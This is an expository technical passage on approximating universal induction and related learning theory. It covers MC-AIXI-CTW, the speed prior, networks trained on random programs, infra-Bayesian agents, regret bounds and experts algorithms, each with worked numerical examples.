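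Suppose D = 1, the first bit is 0, and the next six are 101010. There are two trees, each with initial weight ½. The first doesn't use the previous bit to predict the next one, and it gives the six bits, three zeros and three ones, a probability of about 0.0049. The second predicts separately after a 0 and after a 1. The three bits that followed a 0 were all ones, and the three that followed a 1 were all zeros. The second tree gives each group a probability of 0.3125, and so gives all six bits a probability of about 0.098. The odds are now 20 to 1 in its favour. It gives a probability of 0.875 that the next bit is 1, and the first tree gives 0.5, so the mixture gives about 0.857.

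To use this method in an agent, Veness and colleagues add the bits of each action to the context but don't predict them. The depth D counts bits rather than steps, so if an action takes one bit and a percept three, a depth of 32 covers only eight steps.

### Searching by simulation

With two actions and four percepts, there are about a billion possible futures of ten steps. MC-AIXI-CTW samples them by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had recently proved effective in computer Go. Each simulation begins at the real history and moves down a tree of possible futures, drawing percepts from the mixture. When it reaches an unbuilt part of the tree, it adds a node and acts at random up to the horizon. It then uses its rewards to update the average at every node it passed. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

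Within the tree, the search tries each action once and then picks the one with the highest score:

average reward + C · √( ln T(h) / T(ha) )

The average is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, T(h) is the number of simulations that have passed through history h, and T(ha) is the number that then took action a. The second term favours actions the search has rarely tried. Suppose one action has an average of 0.6 after 90 tries and another has 0.4 after 10. With C = 1, the scores are about 0.83 and 1.08, so the search tries the second action again. With C = 0.3, they are about 0.67 and 0.60, so the search tries the first.

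The mixture also updates on the simulated percepts, so the search values an action partly for the information it would bring, as AIXI does. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the optimal values under the mixture for the chosen horizon, and the probability of picking a suboptimal action goes to 0.

### What the agent learned to play

The test problems were small and included mazes, noughts and crosses, a three-card poker game, and a puzzle in which the agent listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger. The largest was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sensed only part of its surroundings. The comparison algorithms were U-Tree, which grows a decision tree over past observations, and Active-LZ, which builds its contexts with a method from data compression. MC-AIXI-CTW came close to optimal play in most of the smaller problems and did better overall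 than either algorithm. In Pac-Man it learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts when they were vulnerable.

In rock-paper-scissors, the agent had to discover that its opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper. Counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, this strategy averages 0.25 per round. An agent that ignores the past can average at most about 0.05, by randomly mixing paper and scissors, because it can't tell when the opponent is about to repeat rock.

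### What survives the approximation

The guarantee about prediction still holds if the environment is a tree source of depth at most D, meaning that some context tree of that depth gives the true probabilities. If a tree with five leaves is enough, the mixture's log loss over a million predicted bits is at most about 58 bits higher than that of the best such tree. Up to 9 of those bits come from having to find the tree, and the other 49 from having to estimate its five probabilities. The total keeps growing slowly because the agent must estimate the probabilities ever more precisely, but the average per predicted bit goes to 0.

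If the environment has a longer memory than the tree can cover, the bound still compares the agent with the best tree, but that tree may predict poorly. For example, if the light game has a dark phase longer than the tree can cover, and nothing more recent records the colour, no tree does better than a coin flip at predicting whether a press matches the colour.

The search guarantee also covers only planning in the mixture, and it requires enough simulations without specifying how many. Even a perfect search would only make the agent Bayes-optimal for its horizon, so it could still stop exploring too early. The agent lacks AIXI's main advantage, a class that covers every computable environment.

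### Charging programs for their time

The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, keeps all the programs but gives less weight to slow ones. In a variant that Daniel Filan, Leike and Hutter analysed in 2016, a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to print a string adds 2^(−ℓ)/t to the string's probability.

Solomonoff's predictor makes at most 100 wrong guesses on the output of a 100-bit program. For the speed prior, the same argument gives a limit that also depends on the program's running time. If the program needs n² steps to print n bits, the first million bits take 10¹² steps, which adds about 40 to the limit and brings it to about 140. The limit keeps rising with n, so the total error may never stop growing, but the average error goes to 0. If the program needs 2^n steps, its running time adds n to the limit, which is then useless because it exceeds the number of bits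 predicted. The guarantee therefore covers only environments that a program can simulate quickly.

Filan, Leike and Hutter proved that their prior also predicts random sequences well if a program can estimate the sequences' probabilities in polynomial time. The prior is computable, but their algorithm for computing it takes doubly exponential time, so it is far from practical.

### Networks trained on random programs

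One can train a neural network to imitate a universal mixture instead of computing the mixture. Sequences generated by random programs follow Solomonoff's prior, and a network's average log loss on them is lowest when it predicts exactly as the mixture does. A network with enough capacity, data and successful training would therefore learn Solomonoff's predictions from the sequences alone.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this with a programming language of seven instructions. They ran each random program for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept up to 256 output symbols. They trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes, on 64 million sequences (500,000 batches of 128). Each network's parameters stay fixed during testing, so it must infer the rule behind each new sequence from the symbols it has already seen.

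Nobody can compute Solomonoff's exact predictions, so the researchers also trained networks on sequences generated by random context trees, for which context-tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest transformer, the type of network behind most language models, matched it on sequences of 256 symbols, and the largest LSTM, a recurrent network, came close. Training can thus produce Bayesian averaging, at least where the best predictor is known. But on sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best.

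Larger networks were better at predicting the outputs of random programs. All the networks beat a benchmark based on the length of the generating program, although Grau-Moya and colleagues call this benchmark loose. The transformers also became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks they had not trained on, such as reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the networks share the universality of Solomonoff's predictor.

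Because most random programs are uninteresting, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained a second network to write the programs. They rewarded it for outputs that would push the first network's parameters in the direction they had recently been moving, a sign that the first network was building on what it had already learned. Rewarding difficult outputs would have encouraged random bytes, which are impossible to learn to predict. A program that prints the Fibonacci numbers modulo 256 appeared by round 512 of training. The expected wait would be more than 53,000 rounds if programs were drawn from a fixed universal prior.

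Although the first network never trained on natural data, its predictions of text, images, speech and music improved steadily during training, following a power law in the amount of computation. It also learned to reverse strings and add numbers from examples in its input. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters. Cowsik and colleagues used some text and DNA to choose the training settings, but not to train the networks.

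In the same experiments, a network trained on the fixed universal prior improved much more slowly and showed little ability to learn from examples. Programs are evidently a rich source of training data, but the weights recommended in the theory worked poorly for choosing which ones to train on. The improved training data also come from a distribution that keeps changing, so the theorem that training leads to one particular universal mixture no longer applies directly.

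### Do large models approximate universal induction?

Ebtekar and colleagues think there is preliminary evidence that they do. Language models learn new tasks from examples in a way that some researchers have compared to Bayesian inference. Networks also seem to favour simple functions even before training. For example, Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that wide networks have disproportionately many parameter settings that compute functions a much narrower network could also compute. But a narrow network is not the same as a short program, and Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the preference extends to all short programs.

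*Solomonoff induction* (2026) is more sceptical. It discusses work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who studied how often a network with random parameters computes each Boolean function and found that simple functions come up more often. They see a "qualitative similarity" to Solomonoff induction, but favouring simple functions is still far from weighting every program by its length.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a low log loss does not show that a model weighs programs by their length. Context-tree weighting supports this, since it predicts tree sources extremely well without considering any other kind of program. A better test would use sequences that both a short and a long program can explain, but for which the two programs predict different continuations.

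The claim is therefore plausible as a rough analogy, but the evidence does not establish that any large model has Solomonoff's guarantees. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show how much accuracy even a very good approximation can lose. They measure a learned predictor by its relative entropy η from the ideal mixture, summed over the whole sequence. The extra squared error is at most about 0.7 · η when averaged over environments according to the prior, but it can be of order η/w(μ) in a single environment μ with prior weight w(μ).

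For example, suppose the mixture gives the first few symbols of some sequence a probability of one in a million. A predictor copies the mixture everywhere, except that after those symbols it flips a coin for each of the next 10,000 bits. Each flip adds at most one bit of loss, but only one in a million sequences drawn from the mixture starts with those symbols, so η is at most 0.01. In an environment that always produces this sequence, the predictor guesses for 10,000 steps, and its total squared error is at least 5,000. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order occur in infinitely many computable environments. They suggest giving important but rare environments a larger share of the training data, because the bound for a family of environments depends on that share.

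### From predicting to planning

An agent that plans with a learned predictor is likely to act on the predictor's rare errors, because a planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Suppose an agent can either take a safe reward of 0.5 or enter a sequence of ten binary actions. Every sequence gives a reward of 0. The model predicts this with certainty for all but one sequence, for which it predicts a reward of 1 with probability 0.99. If the training data come from uniformly random actions, that sequence occurs on average once in 1,024 attempts, so the error adds only about 0.0065 bits to the average log loss per attempt. The planner nevertheless chooses that sequence immediately, because its predicted expected reward of 0.99 exceeds the safe reward of 0.5.

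The bound for planning with an approximate model does not help here, because it depends on the largest error after any history and action, not the average error. The log-loss bound for a Bayesian mixture limits how often its predictions can be badly wrong on the path the agent takes, and an exact Bayesian would lower its estimate after a bad result. A trained network must make the same correction from the symbols in its input, in a situation that its training data hardly covered. If the ten actions lead into a trap, the agent cannot recover even if it then corrects its estimate perfectly.

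## Guarantees that need only part of the truth

A single wrong prediction in a detailed model can mislead a planner. A model that leaves most of the world undescribed avoids this problem if everything it does predict is correct. Some approaches therefore require only a true claim about the environment or a strategy that works, rather than a candidate that matches the true environment.

### A true claim instead of a true environment

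Suppose an agent can play two slot machines. The rewards of the first follow no computable pattern, but they average at least 0.6 over any ten pulls in a row. The second always pays 0.5. No computable candidate matches the first machine, so the theorems about how well a Bayesian agent acts do not apply. But the agent can still choose the better machine if it knows only that the first averages at least 0.6.

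To use such a claim, the agent can treat it as a set of probability distributions, here all those under which any ten pulls in a row average at least 0.6. It assigns no probabilities within the set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. The agent then values a plan by its worst expected reward over the set Ψ:

E_Ψ[reward] = min_{P ∈ Ψ} E_P[reward]

By this standard, ten pulls of the first machine are worth 0.6 each, and ten pulls of the second are worth 0.5 each. The set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Adding these averages never changes the worst case, because an average of two expected rewards is never below the smaller one.

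Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy have developed this idea into a theory of learning agents called infra-Bayesianism. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, written under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, starts with the problem of an agent too small to model its whole world. Such an agent can still learn a property of that world, such as "every other bit is a 0". An infra-Bayesian agent treats each such hypothesis as a set of possible environments, and can have a prior over many of them. It plans as if an opponent called Murphy picked the worst environment in each set. If no such opponent exists, the agent usually gets more reward than it was guaranteed.

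Brittany Gelb's online series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes how sets of distributions can also help an agent that merges histories into states. Hutter's method averages over the histories in a state, but a set-valued process can keep all the distributions those histories produce. In the example of the door that opens on even steps, trying the door from outside is worth 0.4 at every step, so its worst-case value is also 0.4 and the agent loses nothing by ignoring the step number.

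### Updating a set

Updating such a set takes more than applying Bayes' rule to each member. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then calls "heads" or "tails". It considers two environments. In COPY, it gets 1 if its call matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for calling "tails" and 0 for calling "heads". If the coin shows tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it calls.

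| Policy | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| call what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| always call "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the best deterministic policy is to always call "tails". If the coin then shows heads, each call gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both calls therefore have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

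The remedy is to keep track of the value of the branch that did not happen. Had the coin shown tails, the agent would have called "tails", which contributes 0.5 to the plan's value in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The current call has a weight of ½, so calling "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Calling "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are again 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent calls "tails" as planned.

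Each member of an infra-Bayesian belief therefore has three parts, a distribution P, a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a reward function f at

λ · E_P[f] + b

After an observation, λ · P keeps only the part that agrees with it, and the offset b grows by the value of the part that the observation ruled out. A Bayesian with a single distribution doesn't need the offset, because the offset adds the same amount to the value of every action. With several distributions, different offsets can change which distribution is the worst case.

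### Regret against a guarantee

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study how fast such an agent can learn. In each round, the agent chooses an action and receives an observation that determines its reward. A hypothesis M assigns each action a convex set of distributions over observations. M is true if, after any history, the actual distribution lies in the set for the action taken. The distribution may change from round to round and depend on the agent's past behaviour.

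Let f_M(a) be the worst expected reward of action a under M. The regret of a policy π after T rounds is then

max_{μ consistent with M} ( T · maxₐ f_M(a) − E^π_μ[total reward] )

This compares the agent's reward with the best guarantee that M offers. If M guarantees an average of 0.6 per round and the agent averages 0.58 over 1,000 rounds, its total reward is 20 below the guarantee. A stricter standard would compare the agent's reward with that of the best policy in hindsight, but Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem that, under this standard, regret on some problems of this kind is exponential in episode length.

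A round can last many steps, and then the "action" is a plan or policy for all of them. This helps in the A-and-B example, where B gives 1 only after another B and A always gives 0.4. The claim "ten Bs in a row average at least 0.9" holds whatever came before, since at most the first B can fail to give 1. An agent that chooses ten actions at a time can learn this claim and average at least 0.9 per step in the long run, without learning why B sometimes fails.

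The algorithm of Appel and Kosoy keeps an estimate of what each action leads to. If a hypothesis nearly agrees with the estimate on the actions the agent takes, the data will not distinguish them, so the agent should choose actions that do well under that hypothesis. The decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε), measures how much regret per round is unavoidable against hypotheses at a distance of about ε from the estimate. The regret satisfies

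regret ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate's total inaccuracy is at most β, and with the same probability it overestimates the rewards by at most α in total.

Overestimation needs its own limit because an estimate can agree with a true claim and still be too optimistic. Suppose a hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm that yields 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis, however long the agent waits. An estimator that works like a betting market solves this. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the estimate strays outside the hypothesis's set while the hypothesis is true. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits when rewards fall short of the estimate. The estimator sets the odds to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit forever.

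For N hypotheses, β is at most ln(2N/δ). The A-and-B example has 1,024 plans of ten actions, each with ten possible guarantees from 0.1 to 1, which makes 10,240 hypotheses. For δ = 0.01, the total inaccuracy is at most about 14.5 for any number of rounds. The limit on overestimation grows with √T, so it is about 4,700 after a million rounds, or 0.0047 per round.

These results nearly settle which classes an agent can learn with regret of order T^p for some p below 1. Such regret is achievable if dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and a good enough estimator exists. No agent can achieve it if dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. The exact rates remain open. For example, if dec(ε) shrinks like √ε, the upper bound grows like T^(3/4), apart from the estimator's errors, while the lower bound grows only like T^(1/2).

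Appel and Kosoy also improve two earlier bounds. For robust linear bandits, where Z numbers specify each hypothesis, the bound in Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) was proportional to Z², and the new one is proportional to Z. For episodic decision processes with set-valued transitions, the bound on total regret over T episodes grows like √T instead of T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. With 1,000 times as many episodes, the bound on average regret falls by a factor of about 32 instead of 10.

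### How much caution costs

A worst-case planner can be too cautious. If the A-and-B agent considers only claims about single steps, the strongest true claim about B is that it gives at least 0, so the agent chooses A and gives up more than half of what it could earn.

Appel and Kosoy reply that several hypotheses can be true at once. If an arm reliably gives a reward of 0.8, then "at least 0.6" and "at least 0.8" are both true. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis must get about as much reward as the strongest true hypothesis guarantees, so it takes advantage of a favorable environment if its class contains a hypothesis that describes what makes the environment favorable. The agent is therefore too cautious only if the true hypotheses in its class are too weak.

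In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. In one test, the agent chooses between two arms. The first gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change at every step, possibly in response to the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of reward. At worst, its chance of reward on a given step is 0.3 lower than if it had pulled the first arm, whereas an agent that always pulls the first arm can be 0.5 worse off than if it had pulled the second.

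This comparison favors the infra-Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agents' priors put all their weight on one corner of the possible range, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have led a Bayesian agent to choose the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent also doesn't learn anything in this test. It would stay with the second arm even if the first had given higher rewards for a long time, because an adversary could be using those rewards as bait.

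A second test does involve learning, because the agent does not know which of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The reported regrets imply that this chance is 1% per pull and that each run lasts 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better, but none to whether the world is risky.

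| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampler | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

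In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about 100 times the Bayesian's, because it keeps pulling the worse arm. The percentiles leave out the 1% of worlds that are risky, but including them would not reverse the comparison. Even if the Bayesian pulled the trapped arm 100 times in each, its average regret would rise by only 9.6.

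The prior also had to be very wrong to make the Bayesian incautious. In a risky world, catastrophes on the trapped arm lose an average of 10 per pull. A greedy Bayesian that knows which arm is better apart from catastrophes avoids the trapped arm if it gives risky worlds a probability above 4%, since 0.7 − 0.04 · 10 = 0.3. So a Bayesian that gave the two kinds of world equal probability would also have been cautious. The experiment shows that an agent can get this protection without choosing a prior, but a moderately careful prior would also have provided it.

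The third test was Newcomb's problem. The agent can take an opaque box alone or also take a transparent box containing 1 dollar. A predictor puts 10 dollars in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave the transparent one. The best policy is to take only the opaque box if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55 and both if it is below, and the infra-Bayesian agent did this. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so the test shows that it can plan when the environment responds to its policy, but not that it can learn such an environment.

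### Missing probability as ignorance

AIXI's mixture can also be treated as a set of probability distributions. Some of the mixture's probability is missing because some programs stop producing percepts, and this missing probability is usually interpreted as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that it may instead represent ignorance about what comes next. The mixture then stands for all probability distributions that give every event at least the probability the mixture gives it. Each one distributes the missing probability differently.

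They value a plan by its Choquet integral, a way to average when probabilities do not add up. For a non-negative total reward f and a semimeasure ν, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db

Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and ν gives probability 0.6 to a reward of 1 and 0.3 to a reward of 0.5, leaving 0.1 missing. The probability of a reward of at least b is 0.9 for b up to 0.5 and 0.6 for b between 0.5 and 1, so the Choquet integral is 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.75. The worst distribution in the set assigns the missing 0.1 to a reward of 0, so its expected reward is also 0.75. The Choquet integral always equals the lowest expected reward over the set.

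Wyeth and Hutter prove that this valuation matches the standard one if rewards are never negative and 0 is among them, because death and the worst case an ignorant agent considers are then both worth 0. If 0 is not a possible reward, treating a stopped program as death can recommend different actions from treating it as ignorance. In a version of their example with the rewards halved, a safe action gives ½. A risky action gives 1, but each time the agent takes it, the environment's program has a 50% chance of stopping before it gives the reward. With γ = ½, always choosing the safe action is worth ½. Always choosing the risky one is worth ⅓ if stopping means death. If stopping means ignorance, it is worth ⅔, because the agent still counts on at least ½ at every step from then on.

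The Choquet valuation also extends to goals other than reward, and for suitable goals a program can approximate it from below. Under the death interpretation, such an approximation is not always possible, for example when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and that one might instead look for a principled way to distribute the missing probability.

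Their set also does not solve misspecification. It contains the true environment only if that environment gives every event at least as much probability as the mixture does. The set therefore excludes a deterministic environment whenever the mixture gives any probability to a percept that the environment never produces.

### When the opponent reacts

An agent can also use an experts algorithm, which compares strategies by their results and needs no hypotheses about the world. The algorithm combines the advice of several strategies, called experts, so that in the long run the agent does about as well as the best expert would have done against the same sequence of moves by the environment.

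The last condition causes trouble if the agent's actions affect those moves. For example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player might earn 0.6 per round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and the other player 0. Over 100 rounds against an opponent that plays tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects earns 1 + 99 · 0.2 = 20.8. Against the moves the opponent actually made, one cooperation and 99 defections, an expert that always cooperates would have earned only 0.6. The agent therefore has no regret. But if it had cooperated in every round, the opponent would have cooperated too, and the agent would have earned 60.

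*How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (de Farias and Megiddo, 2003) proposes an algorithm that scores each expert only by the rewards earned while the agent was following it. The agent follows one expert for a phase of several rounds, and the phases get longer each time it returns to that expert. In phase i, it picks an expert at random with probability 1/i, and otherwise follows the one with the highest average reward so far.

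The phases must be long because single rounds against tit-for-tat favour defection. Cooperating for one round after a defection gives 0, while defecting for one round after a cooperation gives 1. Over a phase of ten rounds, cooperating after a defection averages 0.54 per round, and defecting after a cooperation averages 0.28. The agent can therefore learn to cooperate, although nothing in the algorithm describes how the opponent works.

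De Farias and Megiddo prove that, against any opponent, the agent's long-run average reward is at least as high as the long-run average each expert earned in the phases when the agent followed it. They also prove that the agent matches what the best expert would have earned if the agent had followed it from the beginning, provided that the opponent is "flexible", which means that an expert's average reward approaches the same limit, fast enough, from any history.

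Tit-for-tat is flexible with respect to both experts because it responds only to the agent's last move, but an opponent that defects forever after a single defection is not flexible. The agent tries defection sooner or later, after which cooperation always earns 0 and the agent can get at most 0.2. The first result still holds, because cooperation now has a poor record too. De Farias and Megiddo show that no algorithm can avoid this problem in general, since an opponent may reward only players who began with a particular secret sequence of moves.

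### Strategies that keep their promises

Even in a single round, it can be unclear what an action would have earned. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider an agent that chooses between a guaranteed ½ and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the guaranteed ½ in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option a deterministic agent chooses, the other would seemingly have paid ½ more. Its regret therefore grows by ½ in every round, even if it always takes the guaranteed ½, which is clearly sensible.

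Their standard uses only rewards that the agent actually receives. A hypothesis recommends an action in each round and promises a reward for it. The agent also makes an estimate of its own reward in each round, and it must meet two conditions:

- **No overestimation:** in the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation. Over those tests, the sum of the rewards minus the promises must fall towards minus infinity along the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

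In the example, one hypothesis recommends the certain ½ and promises ½. The reward always matches this promise, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. The agent's estimates must then eventually be at least ½, and because it may not overestimate, it must earn at least ½ on average. It can do this only by taking the certain ½ in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

The same reasoning applies to the two slot machines. If each decision covers ten pulls, the hypothesis "play the first machine", with a promised reward of 0.6, always holds, so the agent eventually earns at least 0.6 on average. Single pulls would not be enough, because the agent might test the hypothesis on the machine's bad steps.

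The standard also covers facts that an agent could calculate in principle but not in practice, which is part of what Demski and Garrabrant call logical uncertainty. Suppose that in round t the agent chooses between a known reward x and a reward equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. If no feasible computation predicts these digits better than chance, an agent that meets the standard learns to choose the digit when x is below ½ and the known reward when x is above ½.

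The drawback is that these agents are myopic. Each tries to maximize its reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds. The theory also predicts little about games. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two such agents can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it can guarantee itself with a single fixed action. That guarantee is 0 in matching pennies and 0.2 in the prisoner's dilemma above. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents can learn to cooperate even though they care only about the current round, for example if each happens to test defection only when the other does. But they can also settle on patterns that give each of them barely more than 0.2.

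### False claims, traps and computing time

A set-valued hypothesis can also be false. If the first slot machine averages only 0.58, "at least 0.6" is wrong and its guarantee no longer holds. The agent can guard against this by using looser claims, the loosest being "anything can happen", which is always true. Appel and Kosoy do this in one proof, enlarging each hypothesis slightly so that it also covers its neighbours. But looser claims guarantee less. "At least 0.5" is true of the first machine but gives the agent no reason to choose it over the second. A designer therefore has to ask how much the strongest true claim in the class guarantees, rather than whether the class contains the true environment. This is a weaker requirement, but even the strongest true claim may guarantee too little to be useful.

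Traps limit how much reward a true hypothesis can guarantee. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a hypothesis must hold in every round after any history. If pulling a lever once ends all reward, then every action gives 0 after some history, so no true hypothesis can guarantee more than 0. An agent that has pulled the lever therefore still satisfies the regret bound. Treating the agent's whole life as one round would allow stronger claims, but the agent would have no later rounds in which to use what it learned. Sets also don't help when the first press of one of two buttons decides all future reward and the agent has no clue which button is which.

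Methods that test strategies may lead an agent into a trap. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 per step, and a hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 for each pull of the lever. The agent can't keep estimating more than 0.9 without overestimating its reward, so the hypothesis predicts more than the agent does, and Oesterheld and colleagues' standard requires the agent to test it. De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm also returns to every expert infinitely often, including any that pulls the lever. A worst-case planner whose hypothesis includes the possibility of a trap can leave the lever alone, as the agent in the experiments mostly did, but it forgoes reward in worlds where the lever is harmless.

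Computation is also an obstacle. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the same √T rate in episodic problems. Aryal and colleagues' agent stores only the corners of each set, because the worst case always occurs at a corner and updating creates no new corners. This keeps the calculation small, but so far the agent works only for problems with few hypotheses and outcomes and no multi-step planning.

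The agents of Oesterheld and colleagues need less computation, taking only slightly more time per round than their slowest hypotheses. In each round, the hypotheses bid for the right to choose the action. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, and no hypothesis can bid more than it owns. The agent also pays each hypothesis a small allowance, for example 1/(t · i²) to hypothesis number i in round t. The total allowance per round shrinks to 0, which prevents lasting overestimation of the reward, but each hypothesis eventually receives enough to be tested, though this can take extremely long. With the example allowance, the tenth hypothesis can afford to bid 0.6 only after about 6 · 10²⁵ rounds, unless it wins some earlier rounds with lower bids.
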